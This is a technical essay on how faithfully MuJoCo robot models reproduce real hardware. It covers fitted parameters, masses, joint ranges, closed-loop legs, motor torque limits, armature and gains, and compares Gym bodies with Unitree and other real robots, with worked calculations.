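The identified model was useful for predicting the torques that hold up the arm, but its description of the arm itself was unreliable in ways those predictions did not show. Some of the fitted centres of mass lay outside their links. Zakka thinks the fit used the available parameters to absorb effects missing from the model, most likely in the motors and in the conversion from current to torque. The need for the factor of 1.3 supports this explanation. Torque scaling was not among the fitted parameters, so the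 fit could match the torque readings only by changing others, such as each link's mass or centre of mass.

Gravity compensation is also a weak test of how well a model predicts fast motion. It depends mainly on masses and centres of mass, and Zakka did not fit the full inertia of each link, which affects how the link responds to rapid turning. The YAM is bolted down and touched nothing during the test, whereas a running robot has no fixed base and makes contact with the ground.

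### Several models can fit the same recording

Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, work out how one wrong parameter can hide another. In their simplest example, a command u moves a mass while damping resists its velocity v. At each time step the mass moves by:

a·u − b·v

Here a is the response to the command and b is the damping. Suppose the fit settles on a wrong damping value, b̂. Least squares then compensates by changing its estimate of a, and on average:

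â − a = (b̂ − b) × Σuv / Σu²

If the velocity is twice the command throughout the recording, the last fraction equals 2. A damping value that is 0.1 too high then makes â 0.2 too high, and the two errors cancel at every recorded step, so the model fits the recording as well as the true one does. But if the mass later coasts with no command, only the damping acts, and the simulated mass slows down too quickly. If both values were too low instead, the simulated mass would coast further than the real one, and a policy could learn to exploit that.

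A better recording can separate the two parameters. Sudden pushes from rest reveal the response to the command, because damping has little effect at low speed. Steady motion reveals the damping. Such motions are hard to design by hand for a robot with dozens of interacting parameters, so Shin and colleagues automated the process. In simulated tests that included the Unitree Go2 and G1, their method reduced the average error in the fitted parameters by 39.6% compared with the best earlier method. They could measure this error because they had set the true values in the simulator. On a physical robot, researchers can usually check only how well the model predicts motion.

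*Servo sysid* (2026), a project log from August, tests a Menagerie model of a low-cost arm with hobby servos by sending it the commands from real recordings and measuring how far its joints stray from the recorded angles. On recordings not used for fitting, the model's average error was 3.31°. The real joints lagged their commands by only 2.19°, so a simulator whose joints jumped instantly to each target would have been more accurate. The main fault was in the motor values, which made the simulated servos push at full force in response to the slightest error. Fitting six parameters, shared by all the servos, cut the average error to 1.76°.

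A second fit, started from different values, reached an error of 1.90°. Its motor stiffness was about a twelfth of the first fit's, and its motor damping about a twenty-sixth. According to the log, the fits differ because 30 readings per second is too slow to separate stiffness from damping. Both fits would look acceptable to someone who checked only the average error, but a policy trained on one might behave quite differently on the other. These results come from one project and one cheap arm, so they don't show that Menagerie's motor values are generally this poor.

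### ALOHA 2

Work on one Menagerie model, ALOHA 2, included system identification before mujoco.sysid existed. ALOHA 2 is a workstation with two robot arms that a person controls by moving a second, smaller pair. In *ALOHA 2*, Aldaco, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) recorded 11 motions on the real machine, made up of waves that pushed the motors towards their control limits. They then used a least-squares solver to adjust the simulated motors' gains and torque limits, and the damping, friction and armature of the joints.

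The team describes the model as more physically accurate than earlier ALOHA models, but the paper gives no figures for the error before or after the fit. Google DeepMind gave the model an A in 2024, the grade for values that haven't been properly identified. The maintainers may have applied a stricter standard than the team, since the fitted parameters include no link masses. "Identified" can mean that a project fitted anything from a few motor settings to a whole robot, so it helps to check which parameters were fitted and how the result was tested.

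### Legged robots

Fitting a model to a legged robot is harder than fitting one to an arm, because a legged robot's body moves freely and its feet keep striking the ground. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, avoid both problems by hanging the robot up and recording its legs as they swing. They fit four values for each joint: armature, damping, dry friction and any constant error in the measured angle. They also fit one delay for the whole robot, for a total of 49 parameters on a quadruped with 12 joints. An evolutionary search runs 4,096 simulations at a time, each with different values, and moves towards the values that best reproduce the recording.

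The method leaves out the PD gains, which are the stiffness and damping with which a joint's controller pulls it towards its target. Bjelonic and colleagues explain why with the equation for a single joint, simplified here by omitting dry friction:

I·q̈ + d·q̇ = P·(q̂ − q) − D·q̇

In this equation q is the joint's angle, q̇ its velocity, q̈ its acceleration and q̂ its target. I is the inertia, d the damping in the joint, and P and D are the gains. Doubling I, d, P and D doubles both sides and leaves the motion unchanged, so no recording of joint angles can determine all four. Bjelonic and colleagues take the gains as known and fit the rest.

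The team first tested the method on a single motor fixed to a bench, whose inertia they could calculate from its parts and change by attaching a weight. The fitted inertia came within 2% of the calculated value for the bare rotor, 6% with a mounting bracket and 15% with the added weight. On the complete robot, a 52-kilogram quadruped named Tytan, the fit for one leg joint gave about four times the inertia expected from the rotor and its control electronics. The simulated leg still followed the real one closely, including at gains that the team had not used for the fit. As with the YAM, the fitted value reproduced the motion without matching the part's physical inertia.

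They also found that the same fitted values worked across different ANYmal robots, although wear and firmware could leave small differences. If that holds for other designs, one laboratory's measurements could improve a shared Menagerie model for everyone who owns the same robot.

Kovalev and colleagues tested a fitted model of the Mini Pi, a small two-legged robot, by comparing its walking with the real robot's. They removed one motor, bolted it to a table, and fitted its friction, damping and armature. They then ran an existing walking policy on the real robot and in two simulations, with ten seven-second runs in each. With the fitted values, the simulated robot's average displacement differed from the real robot's by 0.16 metres, and both robots gradually drifted to one side. With the joint values set to zero, the simulated robot fell and the difference was 1.13 metres. This shows that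 joint values matter a great deal, but it probably overstates how much fitting would improve a Menagerie model, which doesn't start with joint values of zero.

### What a fit cannot correct

A fit can only adjust parameters that the model contains. Zakka also fitted a model of a custom racing drone to six seconds of flight data and used it to design a full flip. In simulation the flip needed a thrust of 1.5 times gravity for 0.5 seconds, but the real drone needed 1.75 for 0.4 seconds. The main cause of the difference was the battery, whose voltage changes during flight and alters the thrust at a given throttle. The model had no battery, so no choice of its parameters could reproduce this effect.

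One solution is to add the missing effect to the model. According to the April entry in MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2026), version 3.7.0 introduced a motor model that can include heating and the slight unevenness of a turning rotor. But each addition brings more parameters to measure, and Bjelonic and colleagues warn that adding them indiscriminately makes the others harder to determine. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a review of the field, describes training a neural network to learn the difference between the simulator's predictions and the robot's motion, which also requires recorded data.

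The recordings cover a limited range of motion. Bjelonic and colleagues recommend exciting the joints at up to half the rate at which the policy sends commands, since that is the fastest motion the policy can produce. The suspended ANYmal's structure limited the recordings to 2 cycles per second. That covers its normal walk, at about 1 cycle per second, but a policy that learned to shake its legs much faster would rely on parts of the model that the recordings had not tested. Because the legs swung in the air, the recordings also provided no data on how the feet grip the floor.

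## Body shape, joints and mass

Manufacturers can supply data on shape, joints and mass more easily than other data, so these are where a realistic body should improve most on a Gym body. In the published files, a model of a real quadruped has neither the Ant's unrealistically low mass nor the HalfCheetah's confinement to a plane. But its hips turn much further than the HalfCheetah's or the Humanoid's, and less of each leg's mass is below the knee, so it can reach some strange poses and take some quick steps that those models can't.

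### Where the masses come from

MuJoCo needs the mass, centre of mass and inertia of each rigid part. Inertia measures how strongly the part resists turning about each of three axes. For the Gym models, MuJoCo computes all three from the shapes and a single density. At the default density, which is that of water, the Humanoid's total mass is about 42 kilograms. The HalfCheetah's file sets a total mass of 14 kilograms, which MuJoCo divides among the parts by volume.

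Files for real robots usually list all three values for every link, taken from the manufacturer's design software. The robotics simulator MotrixSim includes such files for Unitree's Go1 and Go2 quadrupeds. These are variants for MJX, a version of MuJoCo that runs many simulations in parallel on a graphics processor, and they simplify contact but still list the mass of every link.

| Body | Total mass | Size | Driven joints | Mass in the legs | Source of mass and inertia |
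|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.91 kg | 75 cm tall | 8 | 64% | One very low density |
| HalfCheetah | 14 kg | Torso 1 m long | 6 | 55% | One density, scaled to a set total |
| Humanoid | 42 kg | 1.4 m from head to foot | 17 | 44% | One density, that of water |
| Go1 | 12.7 kg | 38 cm from front to rear hips | 12 | 59% | Stated for each link |
| Go2 | 15.2 kg | 39 cm from front to rear hips | 12 | 54% | Stated for each link |

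The HalfCheetah figures are for the DeepMind Control Suite's version of the body, and the Humanoid figures are for the version that starts lying down and has to stand up.

According to the README *Franka Emika Panda Description (MJCF)*, Menagerie's Panda arm model is a simplified version of the manufacturer's own description, with inertia values matched to a file that the manufacturer publishes.

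*ProtoMotions GTP*, a motion-tracking policy for Unitree's G1 humanoid, controls a variant with 29 driven joints, of which twelve are in the legs, three in the waist and fourteen in the arms. The Gym Humanoid has 17 driven joints and no ankles, because its feet are balls fixed to the ends of its shins. The G1 can correct its balance by pressing down with its toes or the edge of a foot, while the Gym Humanoid has to move its hips or take a step.

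### The weight of the Ant

The Ant's torso is a sphere with a radius of 0.25 metres and a density of 5 kilograms per cubic metre. Its mass follows from the volume:

V = 4/3 × π × 0.25³ = 0.0654 m³

m = 5 × 0.0654 = 0.327 kg

This agrees with the 327.25 grams that Farama Foundation lists for the torso. A ball of water the same size would weigh 65 kilograms. The Ant's torso is about four times as dense as air, so real air would support roughly a quarter of its weight. At 5 metres per second, drag on the torso alone would be about 1.4 newtons, or 15% of the whole Ant's weight. MuJoCo ignores air unless the model file specifies it, so the simulated Ant runs without this drag.

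The Go1's trunk is much smaller than the Ant's torso but has a mass of 5.204 kilograms, about 16 times as much. The file also states its inertia about three axes: 0.072, 0.063 and 0.017 kg·m². To see what these numbers mean, we can compare them with a solid box with sides a, b and c, whose inertia about the axis parallel to c is:

I = m(a² + b²) / 12

A uniform box with the trunk's mass and moments of inertia would measure about 37 by 17 by 10 centimetres and have a density of roughly 850 kilograms per cubic metre, which is plausible for a robot full of motors and batteries. The centre of mass lies 2.2 centimetres ahead of the trunk's reference point and 2 millimetres to the left, a slight asymmetry that a hand-drawn sphere doesn't have.

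A low mass doesn't by itself make a strange gait earn more reward. If the Ant's masses, inertias, motor torques and joint damping were all multiplied by 16, it would move exactly as before. The motors' strength relative to the weight they carry is what matters. The Ant is also the only one of these Gym bodies with an implausible density, since the HalfCheetah's is about 660 kilograms per cubic metre.

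### Heavy legs and light lower legs

Light limbs favour fast, twitchy gaits because a motor can swing them back and forth with little torque. However, the Gym bodies' legs are not unusually light. The Ant has a larger share of its mass in its legs than either Unitree robot.

The position of the mass within the leg also matters, because a small mass m at a distance r from a joint adds m·r² to the inertia that the joint's motor has to overcome. Mass near the foot therefore adds much more inertia than the same mass near the hip. Gym legs have one density throughout, which puts 49% of the Humanoid's leg mass and about 60% of the HalfCheetah's below the knee, compared with 10% in the Go1's file. If half of the Go1's leg mass were below the knee and the lower leg kept its shape, the knee motor would have to overcome nearly five times as much inertia.

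Designers of quadruped robots put the heavy motors near the body to keep the lower legs light, so that the legs can move quickly. A faithful model has the same light lower legs, so its realistic link masses don't discourage a policy from collecting reward by tapping its feet rapidly. The inertia of the motors does resist this gait, but the link masses don't include it.

### How far the joints turn

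The table shows the total range of motion of the leg joints, taken from each body's file or specification. The G1's figures come from *joint configuration*, a set of notes listing Unitree's specifications, so the model file may differ slightly.

| Body | Thigh, forwards and backwards | Knee |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, back leg | 90° | 100° |
| Humanoid, right leg | 130° | 158° |
| Go1 | 297° | 111° |
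| Go2 | 290° | 108° |
| G1 | 308° | 165° |

The real robots' thighs turn two to three times as far as those of the Gym bodies. A Go1 thigh points straight down at 0° and straight up at 180°, and its range extends to 258°. If the robot landed on its back, it could swing all four legs over and put its feet on the floor. A policy rewarded only for speed might learn to run in that position. If the real robot could do it too, this would be an exploit of the reward rather than the simulator, and correct joint ranges would not prevent it.

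The MotrixSim Go2 file contains a second limit that helps more. The thigh can physically reach 200°, but the file caps target angles at 143°. This restricts a policy's commands without misrepresenting the hardware.

Realistic joint ranges prevent the quadrupeds from walking on straight legs, a gait that would let them carry their weight with almost no effort at the knee. The Go1's knee stays bent by at least 51° and the Go2's by at least 48°. The Humanoid's knee extends to within 2° of straight, and the G1's straightens completely.

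The control suite's HalfCheetah file also has two odd joint ranges that look like the result of misplaced decimal points. The back foot can turn through 280°, and the front thigh can move only 0.4° from zero in one direction. If the model were of a real robot, someone could notice such a mistake by moving the robot's leg by hand, but there is no physical HalfCheetah to check.

### Bodies that cannot fall sideways

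The HalfCheetah's torso can move forwards, move up and down, and pitch, but it can't move sideways, roll, or turn left or right. The Hopper and Gym's two-legged Walker2d also move in a plane. Farama Foundation lists nine velocities for the HalfCheetah, three for the body's overall motion and six for the driven joints. The Go1 has 18, because its trunk can move in all six ways and each leg has three joints.

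Staying in a plane removes a large part of the work of balancing. Suppose a body stands on a narrow foot with its centre of mass at height h, and leans sideways by a small angle θ. If nothing corrects the lean, gravity makes it grow according to:

θ̈ = (g / h) × θ

Here θ̈ is the angular acceleration and g is gravitational acceleration. If h is 1 metre, a lean of 1° grows to about 11° within a second. A free body has to use its steps to correct such errors, while a planar body cannot lean sideways.

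This greatly helps the HalfCheetah cartwheel, because its landings can't push it sideways or twist it off course. Each landing would do one or the other slightly to a free body, and at 50 metres per second a small twist would soon turn into a tumble. A real machine would need a rail or a boom to move as the HalfCheetah does. A free-floating model such as the Go1 lacks this protection, so a policy would also have to learn to steer a cartwheel to benefit from its speed. Cartwheels are still possible, though, and a long enough search might find one.

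### Bodies that are hard to topple

The Ant moves in three dimensions, so it can spin while running, but its shape lets it carry on in its new orientation. Its four identical legs surround a sphere, so it has no front and can run equally well with any leg in the lead. A Go1's legs, by contrast, all bend in the same direction, which makes running backwards a different problem from running forwards.

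The sphere also makes the Ant's test for falling largely ineffective. An Ant lying flat on the floor still passes, because the torso's radius keeps its centre above the 0.2-metre limit. It can fail only if it rises above 1 metre, sinks deep into the floor or triggers a numerical error. The Go1's trunk is far thinner, so its centre is about 6 centimetres above the ground when the robot lies on its belly, and a height limit can detect the fall.

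An older experiment suggests how much stability of this kind helps. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained policies on versions of the Gym bodies made for Bullet, another physics engine. Each episode normally starts with the joints within 0.1 radians of a standard pose. The researchers instead drew the starting angles from the joints' full ranges, which often put the body in a position from which it would fall. They ran each experiment ten times and averaged the results.

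The Ant's average return fell only 8%, from 3,422 with the usual start to 3,139 when it trained and tested with the wide one. The HalfCheetah's fell 29%, and the Walker2D, which has to balance on two legs, lost 76%. When policies trained with just the usual start were tested with the wide one, the Walker2D's average return fell from 2,459 to less than 10, while the Ant's fell only to 1,647.

Reda and colleagues attribute the first two bodies' resilience to their stability after a fall. Wherever they start, these bodies quickly settle into much the same position and can start moving again from there. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't isolate shape, since the bodies also differ in their motors and number of legs. The team also didn't vary the joint limits or masses of any one body.

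A realistic quadruped keeps some of this stability. A Go1 that drops onto its belly also comes to rest safely, and if the episode continues, it may lose little reward from a lunge that ends in a fall. A G1 has much further to fall and more trouble getting up. Replacing the Ant with a humanoid would thus penalize careless gaits more than replacing it with another four-legged robot would, even if both models were equally accurate.

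### What the design files leave out

Stated masses are estimates too. *URDF Mass Parameters*, a forum post by Aaron for the robot maker Hello Robot, describes how the company produced new values for its Stretch robot. For metal and plastic parts, the staff entered each material's density in the design software, which calculated the mass from the shape. The Gym files use the same method, but Hello Robot applied it part by part with the right density for each. The method fails for cables and circuit boards, which mix several materials, so the staff weighed those and entered the results.

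As a check, they weighed the finished gripper. It was 224 grams, and the design software had predicted 227. An error of just over 1% is very good, but weighing doesn't confirm the centre of mass or the inertia, and other manufacturers may take less care. One public copy of the ANYmal B's description has a note that somebody edited it to fix the inertias, and the edit adds an entry for a 16.8-kilogram part.

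Robots also change after they leave the factory. Cables pull on the joints as the robot moves, rubber feet wear down, and laboratories swap batteries or bolt on sensors. Added parts can affect a robot's motion more than their weight suggests. Suppose a laboratory mounts a 500-gram camera at the front of a Go1, 25 centimetres ahead of the trunk's reference point. The robot becomes only 4% heavier, but by the m·r² rule the trunk's resistance to pitching rises by more than a third. When it jumps or brakes, the robot may then pitch more slowly than the nominal model on which its policy was trained.

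### Legs with loops in them

Some robots are hard to describe in a model file even when every mass is right. MJCF nests each body inside one parent, so the parts form a tree. Cassie, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, has closed loops in its legs. Ecosyste.ms lists an "achilles-rod" among the parts of Menagerie's Cassie model. This rod would need two parents because it connects to the leg at both the thigh and the heel.

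The simplest loop of this kind has four rods and four hinges, all in one plane. Hold one rod still. Each of the other three could move in three ways if it were free, and each hinge removes two:

3 × 3 − 2 × 4 = 1

The loop can therefore move in only one way, and one motor can drive it. To fit it into a tree, the modeller cuts one hinge. That leaves 3 × 3 − 2 × 3 = 3 ways to move, so the modeller adds an equality constraint, which makes the engine hold the two cut ends together. The Panda model uses a simpler equality constraint to make its two gripper fingers move as a pair.

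MuJoCo enforces these constraints with slightly soft forces, as it does for contacts. Under a heavy load, the cut ends can drift apart, and the simulated leg gives way where steel rods would hold. A policy that slams the robot's feet down could come to rely on that give, which would be a simulator exploit even if the model's masses were perfect. A stiffer constraint reduces the gap but may need a shorter time step to stay stable. Google DeepMind didn't explain the C grade it gave Cassie in 2024, but the loops are a likely reason.

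The file format can add to the difficulty. Many manufacturers publish their robots in URDF, which MuJoCo's *Modeling* chapter calls "more limited" than MJCF. URDF cannot represent closed loops, so whoever converts the file must work out from the drawings where the missing rod attaches. Some modellers omit the rod and put a motor directly on the joint it moves. The simulation then runs more smoothly, but it leaves out the way the rod's leverage changes as the leg bends. The model may be too strong in some poses and too weak in others, and training will favour the poses where it is too strong.

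## Motor torque limits, gains and rotor inertia

Motor values determine how much torque is available to move a leg of a given mass. Training can easily exploit a motor that is too strong, because almost any fast gait benefits from the extra torque. The Go1's motors are far weaker for its weight than the Ant's, so a realistic body removes the worst of this error. But the Go1's file lets its knee accelerate about 20 times as quickly as an Ant's joint, and it sets the same torque limit at every speed.

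### Torque commands and target angles

For most types of actuator, MuJoCo's *XML Reference* gives the force as:

force = gain × control + bias

The simplest type, called a motor, has a gain of 1 and a bias of 0. A constant called the gear then multiplies the result. Gym bodies use motors. The Farama Foundation's Ant takes commands from −1 to 1, and a gear of 150 turns a command of 0.5 into a torque of 75 newton metres (N·m). The motor's output doesn't depend on the joint's angle or speed.

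Most of Menagerie's legged robots use position actuators instead. The control signal is a target angle q̂, and the actuator computes a torque τ from the joint's angle q and velocity q̇:

τ = kp × (q̂ − q) − kd × q̇

This is PD control, with a spring term of stiffness kp and a damping term of strength kd (kv in MuJoCo). If the model file sets a torque limit, the engine clips the torque to it.

Real robots often work this way. The policy in *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) outputs joint angles for a physical G1, and a PD controller converts them into torques. Torque commands can also be realistic. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained both joint-angle and torque policies for TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid, and both worked on the robot. In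 their torque version, a command of 1 means the joint's torque limit, whereas a Gym gear can be any number the modeller chooses.

PD control changes what a poor command does during training. A constant torque command keeps accelerating the joint until damping or a joint limit stops it, whereas a constant target angle moves the joint to that angle and holds it there. This makes flailing less likely early on, but it doesn't stop a trained policy from using the motors much as it would under torque control. Ignoring damping, a policy that senses the joint angle can get any torque τ within the limit by choosing:

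q̂ = q + τ / kp

The only further restriction is that q̂ must lie within the range of targets that the file allows.

### The values in the files

The table compares motor values for the Ant, HalfCheetah and Go1. The Ant values come from a reconstruction in the documentation of MuJoCo Blueprints, a Python library for building models. The HalfCheetah values come from the control suite's version, which has a copy on Hugging Face, and the Go1 values come from MotrixSim's MJX variant. Damping is resistance proportional to joint speed, and dry friction is constant resistance.

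| Joint | Command | Maximum torque (N·m) | kp (N·m/rad) | Damping (N·m·s/rad) | Dry friction (N·m) | Armature (kg·m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Torque | 150 | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | Torque | 30 to 120 | None | 1.5 to 6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Go1 hip and thigh | Target angle | 23.7 | 35 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| Go1 knee | Target angle | 35.55 | 35 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.005 |

An Ant motor can produce more than six times the torque of a Go1 thigh motor, because its gear multiplies a control limit of only 1. A comment in Gymnasium's *load quadruped model* tutorial describes the Go1 as having a higher actuator force range than the Ant, but this is true only of the control ranges, before the gear is applied.

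The gap is much larger relative to weight. The Ant weighs about 9 newtons, so one of its motors could hold up its entire body at the end of a weightless arm 17 metres long. The Go1's knee motor could hold up the Go1 on an arm of 28 centimetres, and the HalfCheetah's strongest motor could hold up the HalfCheetah on one of 87 centimetres.

The HalfCheetah is also bigger than the Go1, with a torso 1 metre long. Dividing each arm by body length gives 0.87 for the HalfCheetah and 0.76 for the Go1, whose length is measured here between its front and rear hips. The HalfCheetah's motors are therefore not excessively strong for its size, and replacing it with a Go1 removes very little excess torque, whereas replacing the Ant removes a large excess.

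Another advantage the HalfCheetah has over the Go1 is the springs in its joints, which can store energy when a leg bends and return it without any command from the policy. Some real robots have springs too, but the HalfCheetah's aren't modeled on real parts.

### One step of the Go1's controller

Suppose a Go1's thigh is at 0.2 radians and turning at 3 radians per second towards a target of 0.6 radians. The spring term gives 35 × 0.4 = 14 N·m, which is within the 23.7 N·m limit. Damping subtracts 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 N·m and friction subtracts another 0.3 N·m, leaving 12.2 N·m to accelerate the leg and carry any load on it.

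If the policy moves the target to 1.2 radians, the spring term rises to 35 N·m. The engine clips this to 23.7 N·m, and 21.9 N·m remains after damping and friction. A target of 2 radians would produce the same torque. The thigh motor saturates whenever the target is more than 0.68 radians (39°) from the current angle. The thigh can turn through 297°, so from most positions a policy can command full torque in either direction.

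The knee behaves differently because it turns through only 111°. With its gain, the motor needs a position error of 58° to reach its torque limit. In the middle of the knee's range, each end is only about 55° away, so the policy can't quite command full torque there.

The file also sets damping on the joint rather than through the actuator's kd. MuJoCo clips an actuator's kd term together with the spring term, but applies joint damping after the clipping. If the 0.5 were a kd, it would reduce the 35 N·m spring term to 33.5 N·m before clipping, and the motor would still deliver its full 23.7 N·m. This choice has a large effect at high speed.

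### Armature and friction

A geared motor's rotor spins faster than the joint it drives, so its inertia counts for more at the joint:

armature = rotor inertia × (gear ratio)²

The gear ratio is squared because gearing multiplies both the rotor's speed and the torque it passes to the joint. With a ratio of 10, the rotor adds 100 times its own inertia to the joint.

The Go1's lower legs are light, so armature supplies much of the knee's resistance to acceleration. The masses in the file give the lower leg an inertia of about 0.0057 kg·m² around the knee, and the armature of 0.005 nearly doubles it. At full torque, less friction, the knee would accelerate at about 6,100 radians per second squared without armature and about 3,200 with it. Even with armature, the foot can reach almost 3 metres per second within one 4-millisecond time step.

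The file sets the armature to 0.005 for the hip, thigh and knee, which is probably too low for the knee. The knee's torque limit is exactly 1.5 times that of the other two joints, which suggests that all three use the same motor, with an extra reduction of 1.5 at the knee. In that case, the formula gives the knee an armature 1.5² = 2.25 times as large as theirs, or about 0.011 if 0.005 is right for the hip. With the larger value, the knee would accelerate about 37% more slowly. A policy that flicks the lower legs could therefore collect reward in simulation that it could not get on the real robot.

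The Ant's armature of 1 kg·m² is far higher. Each of its lower legs weighs about 68 grams and has an inertia of less than 0.01 kg·m² around the knee, so almost all the inertia the motor works against comes from an imaginary rotor. The joint accelerates at only about 150 radians per second squared despite its huge torque. MuJoCo Blueprints adds armature and damping because the legs are "a bit twitchy" without them. MuJoCo's documentation also recommends armature as a possible fix for unstable simulations. A large armature can therefore be a sign that someone wanted a smooth simulation.

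That imaginary rotor slows the Ant's legs but also stores energy. At 10 radians per second, one joint's rotor stores 50 joules, more than four times the kinetic energy of the whole Ant running at 5 metres per second. When a swinging leg hits the ground, the rotor keeps driving it, so the leg can push harder than the motor alone would allow. Nobody seems to have measured how much of an Ant's speed comes from this stored energy.

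Other versions of the Ant have quite different values. The one in RoboVerse's *Source code for metasim.cfg.robots.ant_metacfg* has a gear of 15, damping of 0.1 and armature of 0.01, which is a tenth of the torque and damping and a hundredth of the armature. There is no physical Ant robot to compare them with, so neither set of values is more correct.

Friction restrains a policy by dissipating 1 joule as heat for every radian that a Go1's knee turns, and by blocking small movements. The knee stays still until the spring term exceeds 1 N·m, which takes an error of about 1.6°, so tiny, rapid changes in the target don't move an unloaded leg at rest. The Ant and HalfCheetah have no dry friction, so even the smallest command moves an unloaded joint.

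### Full torque at high speed

A torque limit restricts how hard a motor can push but not how fast it can turn while pushing. Mechanical power is torque multiplied by speed, so a constant torque limit does not limit the motor's power.

Real electric motors lose torque as they speed up. Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model*, a technical note, derives this from the motor's circuit. A spinning motor also acts as a generator, and the voltage it produces opposes the supply. What remains drives current through the windings, and the current produces torque:

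τ = (K / R) × (v − K × ω)

In this formula, v is the supply voltage, R is the winding resistance, ω is the speed, and K is a constant of the motor. At rest, the motor produces its stall torque, K × v / R. The torque falls linearly with speed and reaches zero at the no-load speed, v / K. The electronics usually cap the current too, which keeps the torque below its stall value at low speeds.

The table compares two motors with the Go1's hip torque limit of 23.7 N·m. The first is a hypothetical motor whose stall torque would be twice that limit without the cap, and whose no-load speed, measured at the joint, is 30 radians per second. The second is a simulated motor that has only the constant limit.

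| Joint speed (rad/s) | Torque and power, constant limit | Torque and power, DC motor |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.7 N·m, 356 W | 23.7 N·m, 356 W |
| 20 | 23.7 N·m, 474 W | 15.8 N·m, 316 W |
| 25 | 23.7 N·m, 593 W | 7.9 N·m, 198 W |
| 30 | 23.7 N·m, 711 W | 0 N·m, 0 W |

The two motors are identical up to 15 radians per second, so a simulation that is accurate for slow walking could still be wrong at higher speeds. At 30 radians per second, the simulated motor delivers 711 watts, while the DC motor delivers none. With a leg 30 centimetres long, this speed moves the foot backwards at 9 metres per second. The simulated leg could still push against the ground with 79 newtons, well over half the robot's weight, while the real leg would add no force. Rewarding speed during training therefore favours policies that use this range.

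In the Go1 file, joint damping partly fills this gap. Because the engine applies it after clipping, the torque that reaches the leg falls as the joint speeds up:

net torque = 23.7 − 0.5 × ω − 0.3

At 30 radians per second, this leaves 8.4 N·m, or 252 watts. The net torque reaches zero at about 47 radians per second. The net torque in the model therefore falls linearly with speed, but it starts falling at too low a speed and reaches zero at too high a speed for the motor in the example. If a modeller moved the same 0.5 into the actuator's kd, the actuator's total torque before clipping would still reach the limit at 30 radians per second as long as the target was more than 63° ahead. Only friction would then reduce the full 23.7 N·m.

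By the same reasoning, if we ignore the springs, damping limits the HalfCheetah's driven joints to about 20 to 27 radians per second under motor power. The Ant's joints can reach 150. On this one measure, the HalfCheetah model limits joint speed more tightly than the Go1 file, whose knee can reach 69.

This limit applies to each joint, so it does not prevent the HalfCheetah's cartwheel, in which the whole body can spin much faster than the joints turn.

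### The DC motor actuator

MuJoCo 3.7.0, released on 14 April 2026, added an actuator that models a motor's torque-speed limit. Users can enter the resistance and motor constant directly, or give the voltage, stall torque and no-load speed, which manufacturers usually print on data sheets. The engine uses either set of values to compute the line along which available torque falls as speed rises. A separate setting caps the torque.

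The actuator, called dcmotor, accepts a voltage, a target angle or a target speed as its command. With a target angle, a simulated controller first works out a voltage from the error, and the motor equation then turns the voltage into torque. If the controller has gains kp and kd in volts, the stiffness and damping at the joint are:

stiffness = K × kp / R

damping = K × (K + kd) / R

Even with kd at zero, the motor damps its own motion, because its generated voltage grows with speed.

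The defaults can undo this realism, because the controller's voltage grows with the error and has no limit unless the user sets one. Suppose the motor in the earlier example runs on a 24-volt battery. At 30 radians per second, it would need 36 volts to produce 23.7 N·m. The battery can't supply that, but a simulated controller with no voltage limit would apply it. The model would then have a constant torque limit again, even though it contains an accurate motor.

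Motor data sheets usually list two current limits. The continuous limit is what the motor can sustain without overheating, and the peak limit, for short bursts, is typically 5 to 10 times higher. A position actuator, however, has one torque limit for the whole episode. Basing it on the peak value lets a policy sprint at a torque that would burn out the real motor, while basing it on the continuous value prevents the simulated robot from making some jumps that the real one could.

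The new actuator can track the temperature of the windings. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39% per degree, so windings 60 degrees above their reference temperature have 23% more resistance and produce about 19% less stall torque. However, Google DeepMind lists several effects that the actuator leaves out, including that real controllers lower the current limit as a motor heats up and that many motors produce less torque per ampere at high current. Gearboxes typically lose 10% to 30% of the power, and the user has to approximate this loss by reducing the motor constant.

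Optional settings cover smaller effects, including cogging (a ripple in the torque as the rotor's magnets pass the slots in the motor's frame) and friction that makes a joint need more torque to start moving than to keep moving. Version 3.7.0 also lets users enter the rotor's own inertia and have the engine multiply it by the square of the gear ratio, according to MuJoCo. This would prevent an error like the one the Go1's knee seems to have. Version 3.5.0, from February 2026, had already added delays between a command and the motor's response.

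An existing model file with position actuators keeps its constant torque limit until someone finds the motor's specifications and rewrites the file. Robot manufacturers don't always publish those specifications.

### Lower gains for the G1

Menagerie's G1 comes in two versions with different gains. In the model's README, MuJoCo Menagerie (2025) lists the original version's joint position actuators with the comment "needs tuning". On 30 May 2025 the maintainers added a version for MJX with "lower, more realistic PD gains", hand-designed collision shapes and different solver settings, but the comment stayed in the description of the original file. The README gives no numbers for either set of gains. Two laboratories that both say they used Menagerie's G1 may therefore have trained with quite different controllers.

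Gains are settings in the robot's software, unlike mass or armature, so a laboratory can usually choose them and enter the same values in the simulator. A gain is unrealistic if the physical robot couldn't use it, typically because the robot would start to shake.

To see what a high gain permits, we can treat the joint as a weight on a spring. *Tutorial 3*, a guide to actuator modelling on the forum of the company Menlo, does this with the equation:

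J × q̈ + kd × q̇ + kp × (q − q̂) = 0

The tutorial uses the armature as J. For a Go1 knee with its leg in the air, we can add the lower leg's inertia, which makes J about 0.0107. The joint's natural frequency is then:

f = √(kp / J) / 2π

The knee's natural frequency is about 9 cycles per second with the file's gain of 35, and would be about 29 with a gain of 350. A joint follows targets that change more slowly than its natural frequency and barely responds to those that change much faster. If a policy moved the target 2° either way 25 times a second, the knee would move only about 0.3° either way with the lower gain and no friction, and friction would probably stop it altogether. With the higher gain, the knee would swing by about 6° because the target would be moving at close to the joint's natural frequency.

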